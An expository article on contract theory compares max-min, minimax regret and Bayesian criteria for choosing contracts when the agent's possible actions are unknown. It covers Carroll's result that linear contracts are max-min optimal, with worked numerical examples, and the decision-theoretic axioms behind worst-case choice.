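# Max-min, minimax regret and Bayesian criteria for contracts when the agent's possible actions are unknown

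## The contracting problem and three ways to judge a contract

A principal-agent problem arises when one party, the principal, depends on work done by another, the agent, who has his own interests. Contract theory, a branch of microeconomics, studies how the principal can use pay to bring those interests closer to hers. Common examples are a firm and its salesperson, a client and her lawyer, and an insurer and a car owner who decides how carefully to park. In *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026) add the example of a brand that pays an AI agent to write its marketing content.

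In most models of this kind, the principal cannot see what the agent does but knows every action he could take. Without that knowledge, it is no longer obvious what "the best contract" means. She might choose the contract with the highest worst-case payoff (the max-min criterion). She might choose the one that minimizes her largest possible shortfall from what she could have earned with full knowledge (minimax regret). Or she might assign probabilities to the sets of actions the agent may have and choose the contract with the highest expected payoff (the Bayesian criterion).

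### The game

The notation below follows Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, where the game has four steps:

1. The principal offers a contract $w$, a rule that fixes a payment $w(y)$ for every possible level of output $y$.
2. The agent, who knows his technology $\mathcal{A}$, picks an action $(F,c)$ from it.
3. Output $y$ arrives at random, according to the distribution $F$.
4. The principal keeps $y-w(y)$, and the agent ends up with $w(y)-c$.

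An *action* consists of a probability distribution $F$ over output and a cost $c \ge 0$ that the agent bears. The model omits the physical details of the work because only $F$ and $c$ affect payoffs. The *technology* $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of all actions available to the agent. The principal knows only some of them, the *known actions* $\mathcal{A}_0$, and treats every technology that contains $\mathcal{A}_0$ as possible.

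Carroll assumes that at least one known action produces more than it costs, so that $\mathbb{E}_F[y]-c>0$. Some such assumption is necessary. Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen (2018) point out in *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* that a principal who knew nothing about the agent's actions could not guarantee herself anything.

Pay depends on output alone because the principal never observes the agent's action. If she did, she could specify the action in the contract and penalise every other choice. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, calls this a forcing contract, and it would solve the incentive problem. Since she sees only output, the agent is free to choose the action that suits him best under the contract. Economists call the resulting conflict of interest moral hazard.

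Both sides are risk-neutral, which means that they care only about expected amounts of money. The agent therefore picks the action with the largest value of $\mathbb{E}_F[w(y)]-c$. If several actions tie, he picks the one that is best for the principal. This sounds generous, but Dütting and colleagues note in their 2026 survey that a very small change in the terms would turn the tie into a strict preference. The principal's expected payoff from contract $w$ when the agent has technology $\mathcal{A}$ is then

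$$V_P(w\mid\mathcal{A})=\mathbb{E}_F[y-w(y)],$$

where $(F,c)$ is the action that the agent picks.

A *linear contract* pays the agent a constant share of output, $w(y)=\alpha y$ with $0\le\alpha\le 1$, like a salesperson's commission. Carroll proved that, among contracts that do not randomise, some linear contract is always optimal by the max-min criterion. *Optimal Robust Contract Design* (2024) makes the restriction to such contracts explicit.

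### The running example, and what limited liability rules out

Suppose output can be anything from 0 to 200. The principal knows of two actions the agent can take. Doing nothing yields 0 at cost 0, and a productive action yields 100 for sure at cost 4.

Suppose first that these are the only two actions he has. Under a linear contract with share $\alpha$, the productive action gives him $100\alpha-4$ and idleness gives him nothing. At $\alpha=0.04$ he is indifferent, and we assume he then chooses the action the principal prefers, so he works and she keeps $100-4=96$. No contract can give her more, because 96 is the productive action's entire output net of the agent's cost. The tie-breaking assumption matters little, since a share of 0.0401 makes the agent strictly prefer to work and still leaves her 95.99.

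Many other contracts do just as well. For example, a flat bonus of 4 for any output of 100 or more also earns her 96. If these are the agent's only two actions, she has no reason to prefer one of these contracts to another. They differ only in how the agent would respond if he had other actions.

The model also assumes *limited liability*, which means that the agent can never receive less than a fixed minimum. Here the minimum is zero, so $w(y)\ge 0$ at every level of output and the agent never pays the principal. *Mechanisms for a No-Regret Agent* (2020) attributes the risk-neutral model with limited liability to Sappington (1983).

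Without the rule, the problem has a correct but mostly useless solution: the principal sells the whole project to the agent for a fixed price and lets him keep the output. He then bears every cost and collects every gain, so he picks the action with the largest surplus. In the running example she could charge 96. Not knowing what else the agent could do would not lower this guarantee, because the known productive action already makes the project worth 96 to him and further options can only add to that.

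But an agent who pays 96 and produces nothing loses 96, which limited liability forbids. Dütting and colleagues give the practical objection that a salesperson does not typically buy the company from its owner. So the principal has to reward the agent for output without charging him upfront, and the actions available to the agent then matter a great deal.

### What the textbook contract requires

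The textbook treatment assumes that the principal knows the technology. In its simplest version the agent chooses between high effort $H$ and low effort $L$, which give output the probability densities $f_H$ and $f_L$. He is risk-averse, with utility $u(w)$ from pay, and the principal wants high effort. Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, his Nobel lecture, characterises the optimal contract by

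$$\frac{1}{u'(w(y))}=\lambda+\mu\left(1-\frac{f_L(y)}{f_H(y)}\right).$$

Here $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are positive constants. $\lambda$ comes from the requirement that the agent accept the job, and $\mu$ from the requirement that he prefer high effort once he has it. If $\mu$ were zero, the right-hand side would not vary with output and the agent would receive a flat wage. Because $\mu$ is positive, his pay is above that wage at outputs that are more likely under high effort and below it at outputs that are more likely under low effort. The difference from the flat wage is larger when the output is stronger evidence of one effort level over the other.

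So pay depends on what output indicates about effort, not directly on what the output is worth to the principal. Holmström finds this surprising because the best contract looks as if the principal were testing a hypothesis about effort, even though in the model she already knows which effort level her contract will induce.

If the agent is risk-neutral, has limited liability and can choose between two productive actions, the optimal contract that induces the better action pays only at the output level with the highest likelihood ratio between that action and the other. The 2026 survey by Dütting and colleagues gives a numerical example in which output can be 0, 1 or 7. Idleness costs the agent nothing and yields 0. Moderate effort costs 1 and yields 1 or 7 with equal probability. High effort costs 2 and yields 7 with probability 5/6 and 1 otherwise.

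An output of 7 is the better sign of high effort, so the principal pays the agent only when output is 7. High effort raises the chance of a 7 by one third and costs the agent 1 more than moderate effort, so the bonus has to be 3. Expected output is 6 and the expected wage is 2.5, so the principal's expected profit is 3.5. The best linear contract would earn her 3.

The principal's half-unit gain over the linear contract depends on the figure of 5/6. Suppose the true chance of a 7 under high effort is 4/5. High effort then adds only 0.3 to the chance of a bonus, so a bonus of 3 no longer covers the extra cost and the agent drops to moderate effort. The principal's payoff falls from 3.5 to 2.5. She could have protected herself with a slightly larger bonus, but only if she had known roughly how wrong her estimate might be.

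Holmstrom (1979) described the optimal contract as "crucially dependent on the distribution" of output, and noted that it is easy to construct cases in which the pay schedule is concave, linear or even two-peaked. In his model, the principal and the agent agree on that distribution before they sign. Carroll (2018), in *Robustness in Mechanism Design and Contracting*, observes that actual performance contracts do not contain likelihood ratios, and that anyone who tried to write a contract from the formula would struggle to state the densities.

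Overlooking an action can hurt the principal more than misjudging a probability. *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* contains an example with four actions and six output levels between 1 and 5.2. The optimal contract pays about 3.93 when output is 5, about 2.04 when it is 5.1, and nothing when it is 5.2, so the agent can earn less by producing more. If the agent has only the four listed actions, the principal's expected payoff is about 2.95.

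If the agent can also discard output, as a salesperson might by hiding or cancelling orders, he takes the most expensive action, which costs 2.2 and always yields at least 5. He then discards any output above 5 and collects 3.93, leaving the principal with 1.07. Holmström describes similar behavior among salespeople with a monthly target, who push orders into the next month once they have met the target or can see that they will miss it.

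Dütting and colleagues compute the optimal contract by solving a linear program for each action, which finds the cheapest non-negative payments under which the agent prefers that action to every other. They then choose the action that leaves the principal the most. Each alternative action adds one constraint to the program, so a principal who does not know the technology cannot write down the full program. She can solve a version that contains only the known actions, but its solution does not guarantee what the agent will do if he has others.

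### Three criteria

She can still evaluate a given contract's performance, $V_P(w\mid\mathcal{A})$, under any single technology $\mathcal{A}$. Let $\mathcal{U}$ be the *uncertainty set*, the collection of technologies she treats as possible. Each of the three criteria turns the values of $V_P(w\mid\mathcal{A})$ across $\mathcal{U}$ into one number per contract.

**Max-min.** The number is the contract's *guarantee*, and the principal picks the contract with the highest one:

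$$V_P(w)=\inf_{\mathcal{A}\in\mathcal{U}}V_P(w\mid\mathcal{A}).$$

The formula uses an infimum instead of a minimum because her payoff may come arbitrarily close to the worst case without any technology attaining it. The only input is the set $\mathcal{U}$, in which Carroll includes every technology that contains the known actions. His principal has no prior belief about the unknown actions.

**Minimax regret.** Let $B(\mathcal{A})$ be the best payoff that the principal could have had if she had known the technology. *Regret* is the gap between that and what she gets, and she picks the contract whose largest regret is smallest:

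$$R(w)=\sup_{\mathcal{A}\in\mathcal{U}}\bigl(B(\mathcal{A})-V_P(w\mid\mathcal{A})\bigr).$$

Under the minimax regret criterion, a poor payoff counts against a contract only when the principal could have done better. *Regret-Minimizing Project Choice* (2023) traces the idea to the statisticians Abraham Wald and Leonard Savage, around 1950.

Minimax regret requires an uncertainty set and a benchmark, and the benchmark can be defined in different ways. *Regret-Minimizing Contracts* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and Marchesi, 2024) uses the payoff from the best contract that an informed principal could have offered. Its uncertainty set is much narrower than Carroll's, since the principal knows what each action produces and is unsure only of its cost. *Robust Capital Budgeting* (2026), which studies a company headquarters and a divisional manager, compares the profit from each contract with what headquarters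 would earn if it knew the production function and chose the investment itself. This benchmark is higher because it removes the incentive problem as well as the ignorance.

**Bayesian.** The principal puts a prior $\pi$ on technologies and picks the contract with the highest expected payoff:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[V_P(w\mid\mathcal{A})]=\int V_P(w\mid\mathcal{A})\,d\pi(\mathcal{A}).$$

The Bayesian criterion takes a prior $\pi$ over technologies as its input. Since a technology is a set of actions, and each action has its own distribution over output, $\pi$ is a probability distribution over sets of probability distributions. If $\pi$ puts all its weight on one technology, the criterion reduces to the textbook problem. Max-min and minimax regret also reduce to it when $\mathcal{U}$ has a single member, provided that regret is measured against the best contract for that member.

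The case with outputs 0, 1 and 7 gives a simple comparison of the criteria. Suppose there are two possible technologies, identical except that high effort yields a 7 with probability 5/6 in the first and 4/5 in the second. The two contracts to compare are a bonus of 3, which is optimal for the first technology, and a bonus of 10/3 (about 3.33), which is optimal for the second. A principal who knew the technology would earn 3.50 under the first and 3.13 under the second.

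| Bonus for an output of 7 | Payoff if the chance is 5/6 | Payoff if the chance is 4/5 | Guarantee | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.50 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 0.63 |
| 3.33 | 3.22 | 3.13 | 3.13 | 0.28 |

A max-min principal and a minimax-regret principal both choose the larger of the two bonuses. A Bayesian principal does too, unless she gives the first technology a probability above about 70 per cent, in which case the smaller bonus has the higher expected payoff.

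In the running example, $\mathcal{U}$ is far larger. It contains every technology that includes idleness and the known productive action. A technology's other actions can have any cost and any distribution over outputs from 0 to 200.

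## What the max-min criterion recommends

A contract can guarantee the principal something even though the agent may have options she has never thought of, including some that are bad for her. He will take such an option only if it leaves him at least as well off as the actions she knows about, and Carroll derives his whole result from this fact.

### What a share of output guarantees

Suppose the principal offers a linear contract with share $\alpha$. Let $V_A(w\mid\mathcal{A}_0)$ be the most that the agent could earn, net of cost, from the known actions alone. Whatever technology he turns out to have, the action $(F,c)$ that he picks satisfies

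$$\mathbb{E}_F[w(y)]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_F[w(y)]-c\;\ge\;V_A(w\mid\mathcal{A}_0).$$

The left inequality holds because costs are never negative, and the right one holds because extra options cannot make the agent worse off.

So the principal knows a lower bound on the agent's expected pay. Under a linear contract she keeps $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ for every unit he receives, which gives her a lower bound on her own payoff as well:

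$$V_P(w)\;\ge\;\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,V_A(w\mid\mathcal{A}_0).$$

Carroll's 2013 note *Robust Incentives for Effort* illustrates the bound with a known action that yields 90 on average at a cost of 10 to the agent. If the agent receives a third of output, he nets 20 from this action, so he will not choose one that nets him less. His pay must therefore average at least 20, and the principal, who keeps twice what the agent is paid, is guaranteed at least 40 on average.

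In the running example, a share of 0.2 pays the agent 20 for the known productive action and leaves him 16 after his cost. The principal keeps four times what he receives, so her guarantee is at least 64.

It is also no more than 64. Suppose the agent has a costless action with an expected output of 80. It pays him 16, the same as the known action, so by the tie-breaking rule he takes the known action and she gets 80. But if the costless action has an expected output of 80.01, he strictly prefers it and she gets 64.008. Expected outputs even closer to 80 bring her payoff as close to 64 as one likes without reaching it. Only the mean output of the costless action matters here. A mean of 80 could come from 80 every time, or from 160 half the time and nothing otherwise.

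### Why no other contract does better

Some linear contract has the highest guarantee of all contracts, including those with bonuses, thresholds or pay that falls as output rises (Carroll's Theorem 1). This result compares single contracts. Letting the agent choose from a menu of contracts would not help the principal, but randomising over contracts could.

A flat bonus of 20 for any output of 50 or more is clearly not a linear contract, and it can show how the proof works. Carroll assumes that pay varies continuously with output, but he notes that the argument also holds for a jump like this one, with a little extra checking. The known action earns the bonus for certain, so it leaves the agent 16, as it did under the 20 per cent share.

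**Finding the worst case.** The contract can be drawn as a curve on a graph with output on the horizontal axis and pay on the vertical axis. Each action corresponds to a point whose coordinates are its expected output and expected pay. Since an action is a lottery over outputs, its point is an average of points on the curve, so it lies in the curve's convex hull (the smallest region without dents or holes that contains the curve). The agent rejects every point lower than $V_A(w\mid\mathcal{A}_0)$, which is 16 here. The principal's payoff is the horizontal coordinate minus the vertical one. Apart from some trivial cases, her worst remaining point is where the horizontal line at height $V_A(w\mid\mathcal{A}_0)$ meets the left edge of the region.

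For the bonus contract, this point has expected output 40 and expected pay 16, so the principal's expected profit is only 24. The agent reaches it by taking a costless action that yields 50 with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise.

**Drawing the supporting line.** Because the worst-case point lies on the edge of the region, there is a straight line through it that has the whole region on one side. Here the line starts at the origin and passes through the point where output is 50 and pay is 20, so its slope is 0.4. In general, the existence of the line means that there are constants $\kappa$ and $\lambda>0$ with

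$$y-w(y)\;\ge\;\kappa+\lambda\,w(y)\quad\text{for every output } y.$$

Taking expectations shows that the principal gets at least $\kappa+\lambda V_A(w\mid\mathcal{A}_0)$, and since the line passes through the worst-case point, this bound is exactly her guarantee. In the example, $\kappa=0$ and $\lambda=1.5$, so her guarantee is $1.5\times 16=24$.

**Replacing the contract by the line.** Now treat the line itself as a contract:

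$$w'(y)=\frac{y-\kappa}{1+\lambda}.$$

The line $w'$ never pays less than $w$, so the known actions are worth at least as much to the agent as under $w$. It also satisfies the inequality above with equality, so the principal's new guarantee is at least $\kappa+\lambda V_A(w'\mid\mathcal{A}_0)$, which is no lower than the guarantee from $w$. In the example, the line is a 40 per cent share. The known action leaves the agent 36 instead of 16, and the guarantee rises from 24 to $1.5\times 36=54$.

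If the line meets the vertical axis above zero, the new contract includes a fixed payment that the agent receives whatever happens. Removing this payment saves the principal money and does not affect the agent's choice of action. The resulting contract is linear, and its guarantee is at least as high as that of the contract she started with.

The bonus contract does badly because the agent can collect the bonus with far less output than the principal intended. A lower bound on his pay therefore guarantees her little. Under a linear contract, his pay and her payoff always move together, so any lower bound on his pay translates directly into a lower bound on her payoff.

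Carroll also gives a shorter proof, suggested by Lucas Maestri, which replaces the bonus with the share of output that pays the agent the same for the known action. That share is 20/100, or 0.2. Suppose that under this share the agent picks an unknown action with expected output $m$ below 100 and some cost $c$. Under the bonus contract, he might instead have an action with the same cost that yields 100 with probability $m/100$ and nothing otherwise. That action would pay him $0.2m$ and leave the principal $0.8m$, just as under the share. So for every bad outcome under the share, there is one at least as bad under the bonus.

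The short proof gives a share of 0.2 and a guarantee of 64, while the supporting line gives a share of 0.4 and a guarantee of 54. Either is enough for the theorem, which requires only some linear contract that does at least as well as the bonus. Carroll prefers the supporting line because it still works when pay can depend on observations besides output.

The theorem allows other contracts to tie with the best linear one. If the principal pays the bonus of 20 only for outputs of 100 or more, the agent must reach 100 with probability at least 0.8 to earn his 16. She then gets at least $0.8\times 80=64$, the same as under the 20 per cent share. The two contracts tie because the known action always yields exactly 100, so pay at other outputs does not affect what the agent earns from it. Carroll shows that every max-min contract is linear if each known action, apart from idleness, gives every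 possible output some chance of occurring. Real work usually has uncertain results, so this condition describes it better than a sure output of 100 does.

### The best share

It remains to choose $\alpha$. For a known action with expected output $m$ and cost $c$, the guarantee is

$$\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}(\alpha m-c)=m+c-\alpha m-\frac{c}{\alpha}.$$

A higher share gives away more output, which is the term $\alpha m$, but it also reduces the term $c/\alpha$. Setting the derivative with respect to $\alpha$ to zero gives

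$$\alpha^*=\sqrt{\frac{c}{m}},\qquad V_P(w^*)=\left(\sqrt{m}-\sqrt{c}\right)^2.$$

With $m=100$ and $c=4$, the best share is $2/10=0.2$ and the guarantee is $(10-2)^2=64$. The one-third share in Carroll's note is also the best for the numbers used there, since $\sqrt{10/90}=1/3$.

The table compares this share with others. The agent prefers a costless action to the known work once the action's expected output exceeds $100-4/\alpha$, the threshold shown in the third column.

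| Share | Agent's net gain from the known work | Worst-case expected output | Guarantee | Payoff if there are no unknown actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 96 |
| 0.10 | 6 | 60 | 54 | 90 |
| 0.20 | 16 | 80 | 64 | 80 |
| 0.30 | 26 | 86.7 | 60.7 | 70 |
| 0.50 | 46 | 92 | 46 | 50 |

A share of 0.04 is optimal if the principal knows the whole technology, but it guarantees her nothing. The agent gains nothing from the known work at that share, so he would switch to any costless action with positive output, even one that yields only 0.01. Raising the share to 0.0401 increases the guarantee to only about 0.24.

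At a share of 0.5, the agent gains enough from output that he would not choose any costless action with expected output below 92, but the principal keeps only half of what he produces. Raising the share from 0.2 to 0.5 increases worst-case output by 12, but the principal gives up another 30 per cent of all output.

If there are several known actions, the principal bases the share on the one with the largest $\sqrt{m}-\sqrt{c}$, which need not be the one with the largest surplus. Suppose she also knew of an action that yields 144 at a cost of 25. Its surplus is 119, against 96 for the original action, but its guarantee is lower, at $(12-5)^2=49$. She would still offer 20 per cent, and an agent with only these two actions would choose the original, less productive one.

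Carroll warns economists against citing his theorem to justify assuming that the principal knows the technology and then allowing only linear contracts because they are easy to work with. In the running example, this common shortcut gives a share of 0.04, a fifth of the max-min share.

### What the result depends on

The proof works only if the agent's possible actions are varied enough. Because the agent might have any action at all, the worst-case point is on the edge of the region, so a supporting line exists there. If the principal believed that unknown actions could only be close variants of the known ones, the worst case might lie inside the region, and the proof would fail.

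The technologies do not have to be large, however. Carroll gets the same guarantees if the principal considers only the known set of actions and the sets that add one arbitrary action to it. The worst case involves output at no cost, but the case for linear contracts does not depend much on this, since a linear contract remains optimal if the principal knows a minimum cost for each level of expected output.

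Limited liability matters because without it the principal would sell the project to the agent for 96. If the minimum payment is not zero, the best contract pays that minimum plus a share of output.

Carroll shows that a linear contract with no fixed salary is still optimal when the agent has another job offer that the principal has to match. Suppose the other job is worth 26 to the agent. The principal could keep the share at 0.2 and add a salary of 10, which lowers her guarantee from 64 to 54. If she raises the share to 0.3, he also gets 26, but her guarantee is 60.7. She has to give him the extra 10 either way, and a larger share makes him care more about output.

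The model also assumes a lowest possible output, which Carroll sets to zero. This is only a choice of where to start counting. If the agent could do damage worth 50, the best contract would pay him a share of the sum of output and 50, so he would earn something just for avoiding the damage. In the running example, the share would be about 0.16 and the guarantee about 55. The principal has to know the largest possible damage, because the agent's pay is calculated from it.

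The assumption that costs have a known lower bound is the one most likely to fail. A negative cost means that the agent enjoys the action or profits from it outside the contract. Carroll allows for such private benefits as long as the principal knows a limit to them. If the limit is 10, the problem is the same as if every cost were 10 higher. The known work then counts as costing 14, the best share rises to about 0.37, and the guarantee falls from 64 to about 39.

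The guarantee disappears once the possible private benefit is as large as the surplus from the known work. In the example this happens at 96, the gain to an agent who does the known work at a cost of 4 and steals the output of 100. Even a 100 per cent share would only make him indifferent between stealing the output and handing it in.

Carroll therefore warns that the model does not suit situations where the agent could gain very large private benefits from harmful actions, such as by stealing all the output. When such theft is possible, no contract is better than paying nothing by the max-min criterion. The criterion then does not help the principal choose between contracts, even if they would work very differently against less extreme temptations.

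### When the agent is an organisation

Principals often deal with a firm or a department instead of one person. Walton and Carroll (2022), in *A General Framework for Robust Contracting Models*, ask when the argument for linear contracts extends to such cases. They leave the other party's internal structure open and start from the set of output distributions the principal thinks each contract might produce. They then look for conditions on these sets under which a linear contract has the best guarantee.

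One condition, Richness, is a version of the requirement that possible actions be varied. Under Richness, if a distribution might result from a contract, so might any other distribution with the same expected output and at least as much expected pay.

The other, Responsiveness, applies when the principal changes the contract. Suppose every distribution that could have resulted from the old contract pays the agent at least as much under the new one. Then any distribution that could not have resulted before, and that pays no more than before, still cannot result. A single agent who weighs pay against cost behaves this way, since he has no new reason to switch to such a distribution.

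Walton and Carroll prove that Richness and Responsiveness together make a linear contract optimal. They also prove a near-converse under a slightly stronger form of Richness: if Responsiveness fails, and the failure involves contracts that are not obviously bad, a nonlinear contract does strictly better for some assignment of values to the outputs.

The main application is a chain in which the principal pays a supervisor, who in turn pays the agent. Linear contracts remain optimal if the supervisor knows everything the agent can do. They also remain optimal if she may know more than the principal but is unsure what else the agent can do, and she also uses the max-min criterion to choose the agent's contract.

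However, the extra layer greatly reduces the guarantee. In the running example, contracting directly with the agent guaranteed 64. With a fully informed supervisor, the formulas give a share of about 0.29 and a guarantee of about 37. When she too is uncertain, the share is about 0.34 and the guarantee about 28.

Linear contracts can fail if the supervisor knows exactly what the principal knows. In Walton and Carroll's example, the agent can produce 75 at a cost of 32 or 105 at a cost of 50. The best linear contract gives the supervisor two thirds of output and guarantees the principal 5. The supervisor then sets the agent's pay based on the cheaper action, giving the agent 80 per cent of what she receives.

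If the principal instead pays 70 for an output of 105 and nothing for any other output, the supervisor has to aim for the more productive action, and she passes on about 85 per cent. The agent's stronger incentive raises the principal's guarantee to about 5.42. This advantage is small, and it depends on the principal being certain about what the supervisor knows. If the supervisor might know of even one more action, which could be anything, a linear contract is optimal again.

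The argument also extends to some settings where the principal's own conduct is part of the incentive problem. *Robust contracting under double moral hazard* (2023) uses the same step from the agent's payoff to the principal's and again finds that a linear contract has the highest guarantee.

### Two readings of the criterion

Taken literally, the max-min criterion describes how principals make decisions. If principals do choose the contract with the best worst-case payoff, the theorem explains why so many contracts are linear.

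Carroll thinks a looser account may be closer to the truth. People who write contracts often cannot state their problem precisely, let alone solve it, so they may settle for a contract that is sure to work reasonably well across a range of rough models. He compares this to Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing, or accepting an option that is good enough. On this reading, the criterion is a way to state that linear contracts protect the principal even when she knows very little. In his 2018 survey, Carroll adds that this property may help explain why linear contracts are common even if nobody is maximising a worst case.

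That explanation works only if linear contracts are special in some way. Many other contracts also guarantee the principal something, but the theorem singles out the linear ones as the best. The explanation is weaker when the principal can predict exactly what the known work will produce, as the tie with the bonus for an output of 100 shows. The looser reading also gives a reason to pay the agent a percentage, but little reason to pay 20 per cent instead of 15, which would guarantee about 62.

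A common objection to the literal reading is that people rarely maximise their payoff in the extreme worst case. Carroll replies that they rarely have a complete prior and maximise expected utility either, and that both criteria are simplified models of behaviour that lies in between. This is a fair defence of max-min as a tool for economists, but it does not show that a principal ought to use it.

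Some uses of the theory need the literal reading. Walton and Carroll point out that their uncertain supervisor actually chooses by the worst case, since the principal's guarantee depends on what the supervisor will do. A principal who wants advice about her own contract also needs the literal reading, because a share of 0.2 is best for her only if she wants to maximise the guarantee.

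## The foundations of worst-case choice in decision theory

A principal choosing a contract needs a reason to rank contracts by their guarantees. Decision theorists usually justify a criterion with axioms, which are simple rules about how a sensible person compares options. If a set of axioms implies choosing by the worst case, anyone who accepts the axioms has to accept that criterion. Worst-case choice is older than its axioms and began in statistics as a way to act on data without a prior.

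### Wald's statistician

In 1939 Abraham Wald began to treat statistics as a theory of decisions. Furtado (2022), in *The Behavioral Implications of Statistical Decision Theory*, describes the set-up. Nature fixes a parameter that the statistician does not know, and the statistician chooses a rule that prescribes an action for every possible result of an experiment. She knows how likely each result is under each value of the parameter, so she can calculate a rule's expected loss for each value, but she has no probabilities for the parameter itself. Wald treated the problem as a game between the statistician and Nature, and his minimax rule minimizes the largest expected loss across the parameter's possible values.

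Furtado's example is a policymaker who runs a randomised trial before deciding whether to adopt a social programme. Suppose the programme is either good or bad, and the trial's result is correct with probability 0.8 in both cases. Suppose also that her loss is 11 if she adopts a bad programme and 10 if she rejects a good one.

| Rule | Expected loss if the programme is good | Expected loss if it is bad | Largest expected loss |
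|---|---|---|---|
| Always adopt | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| Never adopt | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Follow the trial | 2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

The minimax choice among these rules is to follow the trial. A loss is a negative payoff, so minimising the largest expected loss is the same as maximising the smallest expected payoff.

A contract fits this pattern. The technology takes the place of the parameter, and the contract takes the place of the rule.

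### Ellsberg's urns

In 1954 Leonard Savage proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy his axioms acts as if she maximised expected utility under a single prior. This gave Bayesians a strong argument against choosing without a prior. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg proposed a thought experiment in which apparently reasonable people violate Savage's axioms.

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, describe a version with two urns. Each holds 100 balls, and every ball is black or red. Urn A has 50 of each colour, while the subject has no information about the mix in urn B. She can bet on either colour from either urn, and a winning bet pays \$100. Many people do not care which colour they bet on but prefer urn A to urn B.

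No single prior fits these choices. Let $p$ be the subject's probability of drawing black from urn B, so that a bet on black wins with probability $p$ and a bet on red with probability $1-p$. If she is indifferent between the two, $p$ must be one half, and a bet on urn B is exactly as good as a bet on urn A. Even if she is not indifferent, either $p$ or $1-p$ is at least one half, so at least one of the bets on urn B is as good as a bet on urn A.

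Ambiguity aversion is the tendency to avoid ambiguity, meaning uncertainty to which a person does not attach a single probability distribution. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), who survey the large experimental literature on this tendency, describe it as ubiquitous in the real world.

### Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989) suggest that the subject has too little information about urn B to form a single prior. Instead, she considers a set of priors and values each bet by its lowest expected utility over that set. If she thinks urn B holds between 40 and 60 black balls, and utility is measured in dollars, she values either bet on urn B at 40 and a bet on urn A at 50.

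Their theorem states which preferences have this form. The options are *acts*, which assign a lottery with known probabilities to every possible state of the world. Four of the six axioms are standard:

- The person can compare any two acts, and her ranking is transitive.
- Her ranking has no sudden jumps.
- She likes an act at least as much as another if its result is at least as good in every state.
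- She is not indifferent between all acts.

The other two axioms concern mixtures, in which a chance device with known odds decides which of two acts the person gets. Under the independence axiom of expected utility theory, mixing two acts with the same third act, in the same proportions, never reverses their ranking. *Certainty independence* requires this only when the third act gives the same result in every state.

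The urns show why the difference matters, because a bet on one colour can offset the uncertainty in a bet on the other, while a sure amount cannot. Suppose the subject prefers a sure \$45 to a bet on black from urn B, which is worth 40 to her. If each is mixed, half and half, with a bet on red from urn B, her ranking reverses. The mixture of the two bets wins with probability one half whatever the urn contains, so it is worth 50, while the mixture of \$45 and the bet on red is worth only 42.5. If each is mixed with a sure \$20 instead, her ranking stays the same, since the mixture with \$45 is worth 32.5 and the mixture with the bet on black is worth 30.

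A further axiom, *uncertainty aversion*, is that a person who is indifferent between two acts likes a mixture of them at least as much as either one. In the example, each bet on urn B is worth 40 and their mixture is worth 50. A person with a single prior also satisfies this axiom, but she likes the mixture no more than either act.

Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that a person who satisfies the axioms ranks acts by

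$$J(f)=\min_{P\in C}\int u(f(s))\,dP(s),$$

where $u$ is a utility function over lotteries, $s$ is the state and $C$ is a closed, convex set of priors. Her preferences determine $C$ uniquely.

The proof resembles Carroll's argument for linear contracts. Certainty independence implies that adding the same utility in every state raises the value of an act by that amount, and that multiplying all utilities by a positive number multiplies the value by the same number. Uncertainty aversion implies that the value of a sum is at least the sum of the values. Together these properties make the value a concave function of the utilities in each state. So for every act, some linear function equals the value at that act and is never below the value at any other. Each of these linear functions is an expectation under some prior, and these priors make up $C$. The linear functions play the same role as the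 line in Carroll's argument that touches the region of possible actions at the worst case.

The theorem does not restrict the size of $C$. If $C$ contains a single prior, the person maximizes expected utility. If it contains every prior, she ranks acts by their worst state, as Wald's statistician does. A subject who is sure that urn B holds between 49 and 51 black balls values a bet on it as if 49 balls would win, which is enough to make her prefer urn A. If she thinks any number is possible, she values the bet at nothing and would rather have a cent for sure. So preferring urn A is not evidence of total ignorance, and a principal can accept every axiom without preparing for the worst technology imaginable.

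Reading $C$ as a description of what the person believes is also risky, because a different rule applied to a larger set can produce the same choices, as Nehring (2009) points out in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*. In the urn example, suppose a subject considers every composition possible, and values a bet by giving weight 0.6 to its lowest expected payoff and 0.4 to its highest. She values a bet on either colour at 40, as does the person whose set runs from 40 to 60, and the two also agree on the value of every other bet on urn B. An observer therefore cannot tell from her choices whether she has wide uncertainty and some optimism or narrow uncertainty and none.

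### What each criterion gives up

In 1954 John Milnor proposed axioms for choice under total ignorance, where the decision maker knows every option's payoff in every state but has no probabilities for the states. Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, restate his axioms and extend his results. Most of these axioms hold for both max-min and minimax regret, including two that Gilboa and Schmeidler do not assume. *Symmetry* means that the labels of states do not matter, and *column duplication* means that splitting a state into two with identical payoffs does not change the ranking of options.

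A Bayesian cannot satisfy both symmetry and the condition that duplicating a state leaves the choice unchanged. With two states, symmetry would force her to give each a probability of one half. If the second state were then split into two copies, symmetry would give each of the three states a probability of one third, and the total probability of the original second state would rise from one half to two thirds. Most Bayesians give up symmetry, since their priors are meant to assign some states a higher probability than others.

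In the table, an option may be a contract and a state may be a technology. The Bayesian column holds because expected payoff under a fixed prior is linear.

| Axiom | Max-min | Minimax regret | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding an option does not change how the others rank (independence of irrelevant alternatives) | Keeps | Gives up, except for additions that are never the only best option in a state | Keeps |
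| Mixing with any third option preserves the ranking (independence) | Gives up | Keeps | Keeps |
| Mixing with a sure payoff preserves the ranking (certainty independence) | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps |
| A mixture of two equally good options is at least as good as either (convexity) | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps, but never gains from mixing |
| The labels of states do not matter (symmetry) | Keeps | Keeps | Gives up, unless all states are equally likely |
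| Copying a state changes nothing (column duplication) | Keeps | Keeps | Gives up, if she insists on equal probabilities |

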